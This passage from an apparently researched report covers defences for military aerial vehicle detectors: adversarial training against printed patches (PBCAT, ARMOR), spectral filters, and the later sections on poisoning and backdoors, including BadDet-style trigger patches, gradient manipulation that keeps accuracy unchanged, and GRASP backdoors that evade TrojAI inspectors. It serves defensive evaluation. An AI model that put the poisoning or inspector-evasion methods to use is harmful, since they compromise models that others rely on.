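road that leaves out a truck.

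## Training an aerial detector to resist patches: ARMOR and adversarial training

A filter is meant to keep a patch from reaching the detector, but it leaves the detector as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training changes the detector itself by adding attacked images to its training data. It was the only approach that held up in the 2018 review by Athalye and colleagues.

### A minimum over a maximum

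Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single formula. Let θ stand for the model's internal settings, the numbers that training adjusts. The aim is to

minimise over θ: the average, over the training images, of max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) over all δ in Δ

The inner part is the evasion attack, and the outer part adjusts the model until even the worst allowed change causes only a small loss. In practice, the computer attacks a batch of images, updates the model on the attacked versions, and then attacks the next batch using the updated model. Training on a fixed set of attacked images would work less well, because the model could learn to resist those images and little else.

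If the worst loss for an image is small, no change in Δ can fool the model on that image. This guarantee holds only if the attack found the worst change. Mądry and colleagues attacked a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points each and kept arriving at about the same loss, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better but doesn't prove that no worse change exists. The guarantee also covers only the changes in Δ, so a model trained against faint changes to the whole image has no guarantee against a patch.

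Robust models also have to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that separating two classes takes a more complicated boundary when the images can be altered in any allowed way than when they are left unchanged. A small model may therefore have to give up some accuracy on unaltered images to become robust, which matters for a drone with little computing power. Even their best model for the small CIFAR-10 pictures was only 46% accurate under the strongest white-box attack.

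### The cost in computing and data

In ordinary training, each batch needs one forward run through the model, to get the output, and one backward run, to get the gradients. An inner attack with ten steps adds ten more pairs of runs, so training takes about eleven times as long.

Object detectors make this worse, because one image may contain many objects and each may carry a patch. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculated how much computation earlier patch training methods for classifiers would need if adapted to detectors. One method tries several patch positions at every attack step. With ten trucks in the image, ten steps and five positions, it would need 10 × 10 × (1 + 5), or 600, pairs of runs for each update of the model.

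PBCAT, their own method, needs one. The software picks a random square inside an object's box, divides it into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 where the gradient is strongest. It puts a computed pattern in those 32 squares and adds a faint change to the whole image, at most 4 steps out of 255 per pixel. Each backward run produces the gradients used to improve both the attack and the model. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards.

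AP for people rose from 37 to 78 out of 100 against a patch computed with full knowledge of the detector, while AP on clean images fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. Li and colleagues leave open whether some loss of accuracy on clean images is unavoidable.

Their other experiments show how easily patch training can fail. When they trained with square patches but without the faint change to the whole image, AP under attack was 35, no better than with no defence. Doubling the width of the patches also made the detector less robust. They suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the model to learn from what remains.

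PBCAT also needed 118,287 labelled photographs. It started from a backbone (the part of the network that turns pixels into features) that other researchers had adversarially trained on an even larger collection. Li and colleagues consider such a backbone necessary, and they found none for the YOLO family of fast detectors. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, the April 2026 study of a spectral filter, reports a severe trade-off between robustness and clean performance with YOLOv8's own backbone. Even with a different backbone, the adversarially trained detector had a clean AP of only 66, compared with 96 for the older Faster R-CNN.

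An army may have only a few hundred labelled images of a vehicle from the right height. Raw footage is plentiful, but each site has its own camera angle, altitude and light, and someone has to draw boxes around the vehicles by hand. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried adversarial training by fine-tuning on a dataset of this size. The training was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

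### How ARMOR trains a detector on 780 images

ARMOR is designed for this shortage. Its main dataset comes from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), who photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, for *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. Wang and colleagues used 780 of the images for training and 63 for testing. The attacker puts a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof of a car. RAND's Jeep patches were about that size, but most of RAND's flights were about three times as high as the tenth-floor camera, which probably helps explain why printed patches worked in the side-street images but failed in RAND's tests.

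The defender starts with YOLOv3, already trained on a public collection of cars seen from above, and retrains it in three phases.

The first phase is ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site. The software makes ten copies of each image and adds random weather, such as rain, fog, snow or stronger sunlight.

In the second phase, the software blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, leaving only the cars. This should stop the detector from relying on the road, the trees or anything else that appears near cars. But the detector can learn that whatever isn't black is a car, and on a normal street it would then draw boxes everywhere.

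The third phase corrects this by mixing the original images with the blacked-out ones. In all three phases, the software also places a patch of random pixels in the middle of each box and regenerates the pixels on each pass through the dataset. The finished detector takes ordinary images and needs no extra computing.

Blacking out the background takes far fewer resources than the generative model used in an older method, on-manifold adversarial training. That model reduces each image to the features that matter in realistic pictures, and the attack changes only those features. Training it takes about 10,000 images, even when starting from an existing model. ARMOR adds no labelling work because it uses the boxes that people have already drawn for the detector.

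The random patches replace the inner attack. In the formula, the maximum over δ becomes an average:

minimise over θ: the average, over the training images and random patches *r*, of *L*(*f*(*x* with *r* on the car; θ), *y*)

ARMOR avoids the unstable search for the worst pattern. The detector learns that a car with a coloured rectangle on its roof is still a car, so an attacker gains little by just covering the roof and has to rely on the pattern itself. But the worst-case loss can still be large when the average loss is small. Unlike adversarial training, ARMOR doesn't aim for a guarantee against computed patches, so the only evidence for it is experimental.

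When Li and colleagues chose PBCAT's 32 small squares at random instead of by gradient, AP under the patch attack fell from 78 to 59. This suggests that a designer with enough data should prefer computed patches, though it doesn't directly test ARMOR's random pixels because they still computed the pattern inside the squares.

### Attackers who do and don't know the defence

Wang and colleagues tested two digital patches. They computed one against the original detector, before any fine-tuning, to represent an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and the other against the finished detector, to represent an attacker who does. The table shows how the scores changed as the researchers added each part of the method. Confidence is the detector's mean score, from 0 to 1, for the cars actually present.

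| Training | Confidence: clean | Confidence: unaware attacker | Confidence: aware attacker | AP: clean | AP: aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| + weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| + random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| + blacked-out phase | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| + mixed phase (full ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

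Under the aware attacker's patch, the detector's confidence was 0.62 with ARMOR and between 0.14 and 0.30 with the other defences tested, including the filter PAD and a defence based on JPEG compression. For those two, the researchers computed the patch against the fine-tuned detector without its filter, so even an attack that ignored the filters defeated them.

The blacked-out backgrounds seem to have helped more than the random patches, raising confidence under the aware attacker's patch from 0.25 to 0.59. But Wang and colleagues didn't test blacked-out backgrounds without random patches, so the two effects can't be fully separated. The low AP in the same row comes from false boxes, which the mixed phase then removed. When they skipped the blacked-out phase and went straight to the mixed one, confidence was slightly higher against the unaware attacker, at 0.78, but only 0.49 against the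 aware one. The extra phase therefore helps mainly against an opponent who can obtain the finished model.

An aware attacker can lower confidence below 0.62. Wang and colleagues changed the attacker's method in five ways, one at a time. The original attack started from the patch computed against the undefended detector. Starting from random pixels instead lowered confidence to 0.48. An attacker who combined several of the changes might lower it further.

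ARMOR also helped in other conditions. In drone footage of a car park, confidence under the aware attacker's patch was 0.71 with ARMOR and 0.43 with ordinary fine-tuning. With a much smaller detector, YOLOv11n, and a patch computed on YOLOv3, the figures were 0.68 and 0.55.

The explanation is less convincing than the results. Wang and colleagues argue that ARMOR makes the detector concentrate on features of the car. To support this, they estimated how many independent directions the detector's internal signals vary in. The estimate fell from 1.74 to 1.64, but the spread in each estimate was more than 0.5, so the drop is very weak evidence for their explanation.

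### A printed patch, and what a confidence score can hide

In the physical trial, Wang and colleagues printed the unaware attacker's patch and fixed it to a car's roof. Mean confidence in the patched car was 0.01 with the undefended detector, 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 with ARMOR.

The researchers also tested the detectors on cars moving fast enough to blur. They used three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors because driving fast in a small street would have been dangerous. They didn't retrain the detectors for this test. When the blurred cars had no patch, the ARMOR-trained detector's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector. The researchers suspect that training with ARMOR made the detector rely on features of the car that look different when blurred.

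Wang and colleagues point out that the mean of 0.65 is still above 0.50, the usual threshold for reporting an object, but individual cars can still score below it. For example, if half the cars score 1 and the other half score just under 0.5, the mean is almost 0.75 and the detector misses half the cars. If the mean *c* is 0.5 or higher, the detector could miss up to 2 × (1 − *c*) of the cars. If *c* is below 0.5, it must miss at least 1 − 2*c* of them and could miss them all. The table applies these limits to the printed-patch trials, with the possible share of missed cars in brackets.

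| | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, printed patch | 0.01 (98–100%) | 0.38 (24–100%) | 0.75 (0–50%) |
| Blurred toy cars, no patch | 0.92 (0–16%) | 0.95 (0–10%) | 0.65 (0–70%) |
| Blurred toy cars, printed patch | 0.11 (78–100%) | 0.23 (54–100%) | 0.59 (0–82%) |

With the real car, ARMOR's improvement over the undefended detector is larger than this uncertainty. The other comparisons are less certain, because ARMOR's range overlaps with the undefended detector's for the toy cars and with the fine-tuned detector's in every row. Wang and colleagues also report the spread of the scores, which allows a rough estimate of how many cars each detector would miss. If ARMOR's scores for the blurred, unpatched cars followed a bell curve, about 29% would fall below 0.5, while the undefended detector would miss almost none. If that estimate is right, an army that adopted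 ARMOR could fail to detect many fast vehicles that nobody had tried to hide.

Low confidence can also make a detector look weaker than it is. In the digital test, the detector fine-tuned with weather had a mean confidence of just 0.14 under the aware attacker's patch, but an AP of 0.95. AP doesn't depend on a fixed confidence threshold. It can't exceed the share of cars that receive a correct box, however low its confidence, so the detector must have correctly boxed about 95% of the cars or more and ranked most of those boxes above its false ones. With a much lower threshold, it might therefore have found most of the cars without ARMOR, which raised AP only from 0.95 to 0.97.

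ARMOR can still be useful. The test covers 63 images of a street that the detector already knew, and a very low threshold could produce many false boxes elsewhere. The defender also has to choose the threshold before knowing whether anyone will attack. But ARMOR's main demonstrated benefit is keeping patched cars above a fixed threshold, and the gap between 0.14 and 0.62 exaggerates how much better it separates cars from everything else. The printed-patch trials report only confidence, so they can't show how much of the benefit a lower threshold would provide.

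The choice of test cars may also make every detector look more accurate than it is. Du and colleagues labelled the cars on the street by running their own detector, keeping boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 and removing the false ones by hand. If Wang and colleagues kept those labels, any car that the original detector missed was unlabelled, and a new detector that also missed it wasn't marked wrong. An army should have people label its test images independently, then report the share of vehicles missed and the number of false boxes at the confidence threshold it will use.

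### Adding a spectral filter

Adversarial training and filters can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* combines a detector trained against faint changes with a filter that looks for strong patterns.

The filter converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. If the brightness values are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, it calculates three differences:

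(*b* + *d* − *a* − *c*) / 2, (*c* + *d* − *a* − *b*) / 2 and (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*) / 2

The filter measures the contrast in each block from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. It squares these values, adds them up and takes the square root to get a score. A uniform block scores 0, and a block with a black left half and a white right half scores 1. The filter then averages each score with its neighbours and blurs any area where the result is above 0.17. It repeats the process on larger blocks, up to eight by eight pixels, with a higher threshold each time. The detector examines the original image and three filtered versions, and the software merges the boxes the detector draws around objects.

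An attacker can get past the filter with a low-contrast pattern, which the adversarially trained detector is meant to resist. The study argues that any pattern weak enough to evade the filter must also change each pixel only slightly, but its proof establishes only the converse, that slight changes to pixels produce weak contrast. A broad area of one colour can change every pixel a great deal and still produce contrast only at its edges. Combining the filter and the detector therefore gives no guarantee against large, smooth patterns, and its value has to be measured by testing.

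The tests were demanding because the attackers knew the whole defence and the researchers reported results for the strongest of three kinds of adaptive attack on the filter. The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people. The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who used nearly the same tests and got similar scores for the undefended detector.

| Defence | Clean | Patch | Patch on a T-shirt | Patterned clothes | Camouflage clothes |
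|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 37 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral filter | 96 | 59 | 60 | 16 | 5 |
| Training against faint changes | 96 | 55 | 10 | 29 | 40 |
| Filter and training | 96 | 88 | 62 | 70 | 55 |
| PBCAT | 95 | 78 | – | 60 | 56 |

Neither the training nor the filter is enough alone. Training against faint changes did almost nothing against the T-shirt, whose patch covered a larger area, and the filter did almost nothing against camouflage clothes, whose colours limit the contrast. Combining the two worked much better against the ordinary patch and the patterned clothes. PBCAT came fairly close to the combined result without a filter.

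The full combination takes 57 milliseconds per image instead of 23 on the graphics card used in the study, or fewer than 18 frames a second. A faster version with only one filtered image takes 23.3 milliseconds and still reaches an AP of 79 against the patch. Performance on clean images also fell, though the table doesn't include this result. On a large collection of everyday objects, mAP dropped from 0.374 to 0.349 under a stricter measure of how well the boxes fit.

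Attackers who don't know the defence are much easier to resist. In videos of people wearing clothes designed against the undefended detector, adversarial training alone gave an AP of at least 99, compared with the 29 and 40 in the table.

### Which attacks to train on

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) compared attacks that digitally change the whole image, which requires access to the camera feed. They deliberately left out patches and printed objects. The EU defence project FaRADAI supported the work, but the images were everyday photographs.

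The researchers retrained YOLOv3 on images altered by different attacks. One attack, OSFD, disrupts the features a detector relies on, so that it misses, misplaces and invents objects. Another, EBAD, mainly makes the detector give objects the wrong names. These are the resulting mAP scores on a scale of 100:

| Images used for retraining | Clean | Under OSFD | Under strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
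| Clean images only | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

The mixture nearly matched the better single attack in both columns and lowered clean mAP by 2.8 points. Adding clean images to the training set usually reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. When only a quarter of the images were attacked, using a third method called CAA, the detector regained about two points on clean images, but its score under OSFD fell from 53 to 23.

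These figures probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows the defence. Winter and colleagues seem to have tested the retrained detectors with attacks computed on the original detectors. They also prepared the training images in advance, whereas Mądry's formula requires a new attack each time the model changes. The benchmark does support training on attacks that cause different kinds of error.

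Its other main finding is that attacks transfer poorly to modern detectors built on transformers, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. The OSFD attack computed on YOLOv3 lowered mAP by 27% for DINO, a large transformer detector, and by at least 84% for the other six detectors. But those six included DETR, also a transformer detector, and a version of Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone. DINO was the most accurate of the seven on clean images, and nobody computed an attack directly on it, so its resistance may come from its size, its training or its differences from the models used to compute the attacks.

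Using a transformer does not protect a detector against an attacker who has the model. Li and colleagues attacked DN-DETR, another transformer detector, with a patch computed on DN-DETR itself, and its AP fell to 2.4. Training with PBCAT raised the AP under attack to 56. An army could reasonably choose a detector like DINO to make transfer attacks harder, but it would still need to train and test it against white-box attacks.

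### Choosing a training method for a military detector

The right choice depends first on how many labelled images the designer has, and then on the attack.

| Training change | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the site with simulated weather | Patches on car roofs: AP rose from 0.27 to 0.95 when weather was added, but confidence stayed low | Ordinary training time |
| ARMOR | Digital and printed patches on car roofs, with under 1,000 training images | Lower clean confidence, especially for blurred cars |
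| PBCAT | Adaptive patches and patterned clothes on people | Over 100,000 images, a robust backbone and hundreds of GPU-hours |
| Training against faint changes, plus a spectral filter | The same kinds of attack, with higher scores for patches | A robust backbone and 2.5 times the processing time in use |
| A mixture of whole-image attacks | Digital changes to everyday photographs, probably not adaptive | 2.8 points of clean mAP |

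A designer with a few hundred images should start with weather and site data, because they cost little and also improve performance on clean images. ARMOR is worth trying next, provided the test set includes fast vehicles without patches. PBCAT becomes realistic if the army can first train on a large public collection and then adapt the result to its own images. However, Wang and colleagues' failed attempts at adversarial fine-tuning suggest that this adaptation may not work with little data.

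None of these experiments used military vehicles. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) still describes attacks on overhead detection as relatively underexplored, even for civilian images. ARMOR's cars were in plain view from 40 to 60 metres, and Wang and colleagues excluded cars and patches that were partly hidden. A military detector may have to find a truck under a net from much farther away, where the truck covers only a few pixels.

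Blacking out the background could do more harm there, because ARMOR trains the detector to ignore tyre tracks or a gap in a tree line, which may be the best evidence that a camouflaged truck is present. Paint that covers a whole vehicle is another difficulty, since ARMOR's random patches cover only part of the roof and PBCAT became less robust when its training patches grew too large. Before adopting either method, an army should compare it with ordinary fine-tuning by counting how many of the army's own partly hidden, moving and fully painted vehicles each detector misses.

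## Checking training data and finished models: AutoDetect and TrojAI

ARMOR started with a detector already trained on public images, and PBCAT started with a backbone that other researchers had trained. Military developers increasingly work this way because few armies have enough labelled images to train a detector from scratch. But if an attacker has tampered with the borrowed images or model, the army's detector may inherit the fault.

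An army can check images for tampering before training a model on them, and check the model afterwards. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of ways to inspect images, carried out at TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the infrared overlay experiment. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, worked on inspecting models for several years in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results.

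### Borrowed images and borrowed models

Large public image collections are sometimes spread over many websites. When one of these sites lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and replace the images, and developers who use the old address will download the replacements. An attacker can also download a popular model, train it a little further to add a backdoor, and upload it under a similar name. Further training by the army may not remove the backdoor, since the first demonstration of backdoors, in 2017, showed that they can survive when someone adapts a model to a new task.

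Insiders and hosting companies add to the risk. Reese and colleagues describe security researchers who gained access to private models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing platform, and a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training.

So far the evidence of hidden triggers comes from laboratories. People have found models in public repositories that run malicious code when loaded, but Reese and colleagues know of no hidden triggers in real use. Scans of public models with TrojAI's methods also found no coordinated attack, but this is only mildly reassuring because the same methods miss some backdoors in tests.

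### What a backdoor can do to a detector

A backdoor can change a detector's output in more ways than a classifier's, which is a single label for each picture. On the road with ten trucks, a trigger could make the detector call a truck a car, leave out its box, put the box in the wrong place or report an eleventh truck. The trigger could affect only the truck that carries it, or all ten. In one TrojAI example, the detector misses a zebra with a patch on it but finds every other zebra in the picture.

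The trigger doesn't have to be on the target. A panel beside the road could hide every truck in view from the model, and an inspector who looks only for patterns on trucks would miss the trigger.

### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues found no large public collection of military images, so they built a small one called MilCivVeh. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. The images come from public sources. Most were taken from the ground, and the vehicles appear larger than in much military footage.

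The researchers adapted an attack called BadDet. They blended a small colourful patch into the top left corner of some training images and relabelled every object in those images as a military truck. A detector trained on these images should learn to associate the patch with trucks. An opponent could later bring a printed copy of the patch into the field.

They trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, with nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The table gives the range of results across those sizes. F1, which combines precision and recall, measures performance on clean images. Attack success is the share of attempts in which the detector wrongly reported a truck when the patch was present.

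| Share of training images altered | Detector | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | YOLOv3 | 94% | – |
| None | YOLOv10 | 95% | – |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| 30% | YOLOv3 | 77–86% | 17–29% |
| 30% | YOLOv10 | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 62–75% | 35–52% |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 65–77% | 37–50% |

This backdoor is poor because a good one works nearly every time and doesn't reduce performance on clean images. Here the attacker had to alter 40% of the images to succeed about half the time, and the detector became visibly worse. BadDet reported better results on public collections of everyday photographs, with success rates of 49% and 76% after altering 30% of the images.

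The patch may not have caused the errors. In many cases, the detectors mistook objects for trucks about as often in clean images as in patched ones, and sometimes more often. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors. They could have tested this by changing the same labels without adding a patch, but they report no such control.

Detectors can still be backdoored effectively. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, built a collection of backdoored detectors and kept only those with an mAP above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 when the trigger was present. Their attacker, however, controlled the whole training process, while TNO's could change only the images and labels.

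### Finding patches by rebuilding the image

AutoDetect, TNO's own inspection method, uses the same idea as the NutNet filter. A network called an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each image, and it rebuilds unfamiliar patterns poorly. NutNet does this while a detector is running, whereas AutoDetect does it once, before training, and needs no access to the detector.

The software compares each image with its rebuilt copy, pixel by pixel. It then slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image, averages the error in each position and keeps the highest average:

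score = max over all windows *w* of (mean reconstruction error in *w*)

The developer also runs the software on a small set of images known to be clean, to learn which errors are normal. The software then flags any new image whose score is unusually high by comparison. For MilCivVeh, 99 clean images were enough. The autoencoder was trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and training it on military vehicles instead brought no improvement.

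The researchers tested the method on equal numbers of clean and patched images. Each patched image had a patch of 25 by 25 pixels at a random place. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method scores a random patched image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) |
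|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| PAD | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| PaDiM | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| TRACE | 0.92 | – | 0.94 |

PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where software looks for scratches and dents in products. The researchers tried three other factory methods, and all scored about 0.5 on COCO. These methods work well when every normal picture shows nearly the same object against a plain background, but street scenes vary too much for that. One method, PatchCore, is designed to store examples of everything normal, and it used more than 100 gigabytes of memory before the researchers cut its training set to 5%.

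PAD, the slow filter from the patch benchmark, did well on MilCivVeh but poorly on the larger collections. The researchers tested it on samples of those collections because a full run would have taken more than a week. TRACE checks whether a detector's results stay the same when the background changes, so it needs a trained detector. Its scores come from its designers' own tests, so the comparison with AutoDetect is rough.

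### Where AutoDetect fails

AutoDetect's best scores depend on choosing a window that happens to match the size of the patch. The researchers assume that the defender doesn't know this size, but in the main test the window and the patch were exactly the same size. With the same window on COCO, AUC was 0.80 for a patch 20 pixels wide, 0.53 for 15 pixels and 0.50 for 10 pixels. Scores for larger patches were at least 0.94.

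The weakness comes from averaging the error over the window. If the error is 0.05 inside a patch and 0.01 elsewhere, a patch that fills the window gives an average of 0.05. A 10-by-10-pixel patch fills only 16% of the window, so the average is 0.16 × 0.05 + 0.84 × 0.01, or about 0.016, which many ordinary objects could match. A smaller window helps, but even a 10-pixel window scored only 0.63 on 10-pixel patches.

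Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model, but in their own attacks the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate when they altered 30% of YOLOv10's training images. If the wrong labels caused those errors, though, the size of the patch hardly mattered. An attacker could then leave the patch out, and AutoDetect would have no patch to detect. A tool that searches for wrong labels, such as the one in the Pentagon's JATIC collection, would be the better check.

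AutoDetect's performance also depends on the patch's pattern; it found a checkerboard most easily and a picture of a banana with a white border least easily. It would probably miss "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker makes faint changes to the images and leaves the labels correct. Nobody tested it against an attacker who designs a patch that the autoencoder can rebuild. The researchers also did not remove the flagged images and retrain a detector to see whether the backdoor disappeared.

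False alarms are less of a burden when checking training data than in live video. On VOC2007, AutoDetect sorted 95% of the images correctly. Suppose it makes errors at the same 5% rate on clean and patched images, and an army has 10,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned. It would flag 95 of the poisoned images and 495 clean ones. A person could check these 590 images in about a day, or the army could discard them, as long as that didn't remove most of its pictures of a particular subject, such as camouflage nets.

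The army should set the alarm threshold using the scores of whole clean images. An image of 320 by 320 pixels contains nearly 88,000 overlapping windows, so a threshold that 95% of windows pass could still flag most clean images.

### Why an accuracy test misses a good attack

An accuracy test would have exposed TNO's poisoned detectors, as long as the test labels were correct. But if an army split one poisoned collection into training and test images, both sets would have wrong labels.

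A better attack leaves accuracy almost unchanged. In June 2026 Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. The dishonest company wants the model to give wrong answers for a few chosen inputs. At each training step, a computer calculates a gradient, which here shows how to adjust the model's internal settings to reduce its errors. The company adds a second gradient that pushes a chosen picture toward the wrong label:

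gradient used = normal gradient + λ × gradient toward the wrong label

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the manipulation. The researchers trained a ResNet, a common image classifier, for 10,000 steps and chose ten pictures as targets. For each target, they altered 100 of the steps, and all ten manipulations succeeded.

| | Honest training | Manipulated training |
|---|---|---|
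| Correct label ranked first | 93.14% | 93.06% |
| Correct label among the top five | 99.79% | 99.79% |
| Loss | 0.203 | 0.204 |

On a test set of 10,000 pictures, the drop of 0.08 percentage points would mean eight fewer pictures classified correctly. The normal sampling error for an accuracy of 93% on that many pictures is about 0.25 points, three times as large, so no reasonable tester would reject the model for such a drop. In the same experiment with a language model, accuracy rose by 0.02 points while all ten manipulations succeeded.

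These attacks changed the answers for particular inputs and used no trigger. A backdoor with a trigger can be even harder to notice in an accuracy test, because the test images don't contain the trigger. Even if ten of 10,000 test images contained it, the backdoor could lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The experiment used a classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to a detector when the trigger is missing from the test set.

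### How TrojAI tested the inspectors

TrojAI's organisers wanted inspection methods for a buyer who receives a finished model and can't see how the supplier trained it. The test teams, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents. Two rounds covered object detectors, with 432 models in August 2022 and 486 in February 2023.

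In each round, the research teams received some models labelled as clean or backdoored. They used these to develop inspection software and sent it to NIST, which ran it on hidden models. The software had no internet connection and its developers couldn't intervene. NIST kept a third set of models to check whether teams had tuned their software too closely to the hidden set. In later rounds, NIST released fewer labelled models, sometimes just one clean model and one with a backdoor.

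The testers tried to make the backdoors specific. For example, during training they also put the trigger on other kinds of objects and kept the correct labels, so the model learned to react only when the trigger appeared on its intended target. They also tried to make the clean models accurate and hard to fool, because an inspector can easily mistake a badly trained model for a tampered one.

### Reading the weights or rebuilding the trigger

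The programme's teams settled on two main methods. One is weight analysis, which inspects a model without running it. Software calculates statistics from the model's weights (its internal settings), such as their average, spread and largest values, and another program learns from the labelled models which statistics suggest a backdoor. This is usually fast, and one team reached an AUC of 0.99 on several rounds of malware detectors and game-playing agents.

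In trigger inversion, the inspector attacks the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. The calculation resembles the patch attack at the start of this subject, with mask *m* and pattern *p*:

minimise *L*(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*), wrong answer) over *m* and *p*

If a small pattern reliably produces the same wrong answer in many images, the model may have a backdoor.

This search takes much longer for detectors, because the inspector doesn't know which object the trigger affects, what wrong label it produces or where the trigger has to be. Methods designed for classifiers needed an average of 50 hours per detector, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A method called ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds. It first picks a few suspicious pairs of classes, such as trucks that a trigger might cause to be labeled as cars. It then places a trial pattern near the objects and adjusts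 it to change as many of the detector's boxes as possible. After a few steps, it concentrates on the boxes that respond most. It also keeps the pattern compact, because a real trigger for a detector is usually something an attacker could print.

These are the AUC scores for the two rounds of object detectors:

| Inspection method | August 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | – | 0.75 |
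| Simple weight comparison, with a clean reference model | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Simple weight comparison, without a reference model | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Trigger inversion (ODSCAN) | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Both methods worked in the first round, which used only two detector designs and one dataset. In the second round, which used more varied designs and data, trigger inversion still worked, but the simple weight comparison did little better than guessing. An army that buys detectors from several suppliers faces conditions more like those of the second round, so it should prefer trigger inversion and use weight analysis mainly for quick screening.

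Weight analysis is also harder on large models, because a large model doing a simple task has many weights it barely needs, and a backdoor can be spread thinly among them.

### False alarms and backdoors that evade inspection

Finding a pattern that fools a detector doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the detector, because untampered detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial patches. The ODSCAN paper reports patches that fooled ordinary models more than half the time. Its reconstructions of real triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rates alone therefore couldn't separate tampered models from ordinary ones, so ODSCAN also measures the detector's confidence in the wrong answer.

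A model can pick up weaknesses from accidental patterns in its training data, such as cows that always stand on grass. TrojAI's researchers call these weaknesses "natural trojans", and they caused false alarms throughout the programme. Such an alarm can still be useful to an army, because an opponent could exploit the weakness whether or not someone planted it.

ODSCAN has a blind spot for backdoors that affect a whole scene. It looks for a trigger that turns one class into another, but some newer attacks make the detector fail on everything at once. Wang and colleagues, the team that built the backdoored detectors, designed a method called DistScan for these attacks. A detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes before it discards the duplicates. DistScan runs the detector on clean images, counts how often each class appears among the candidates and compares the result with the training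 data. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of class frequencies and *M* is their average, the difference is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

Suppose 60% of the labelled objects in the training data are trucks and 40% are cars, but only 45% of the candidates are trucks. The difference between the two distributions is about 0.016, where 0 is a perfect match. The inspector raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

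DistScan correctly sorted 97% of 288 models, 27 percentage points more than the best alternative. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those same models, though they did the same for the competing methods. The inspector also has to know the class frequencies in the training data, and if these come from the supplier under suspicion, they could be false.

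Inspectors face adaptive attackers too. One TrojAI team developed GRASP, a backdoor training method that alters how quickly the model's output changes near the trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based trigger inversion methods without making the backdoor less effective. The testers didn't design the backdoors used for the table's scores to defeat a particular inspector, so the scores probably overstate how well the same software would do against a capable opponent.

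### What the programme concluded

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. But inspection software often did well on the round a team had built it for and poorly on others. It was fairly robust to changes in model design, but very sensitive to how long a model had trained, how accurate the model was and what its trigger looked like. Combining software from several teams worked better than combining several programs from one team, though performance on the held-back models varied.

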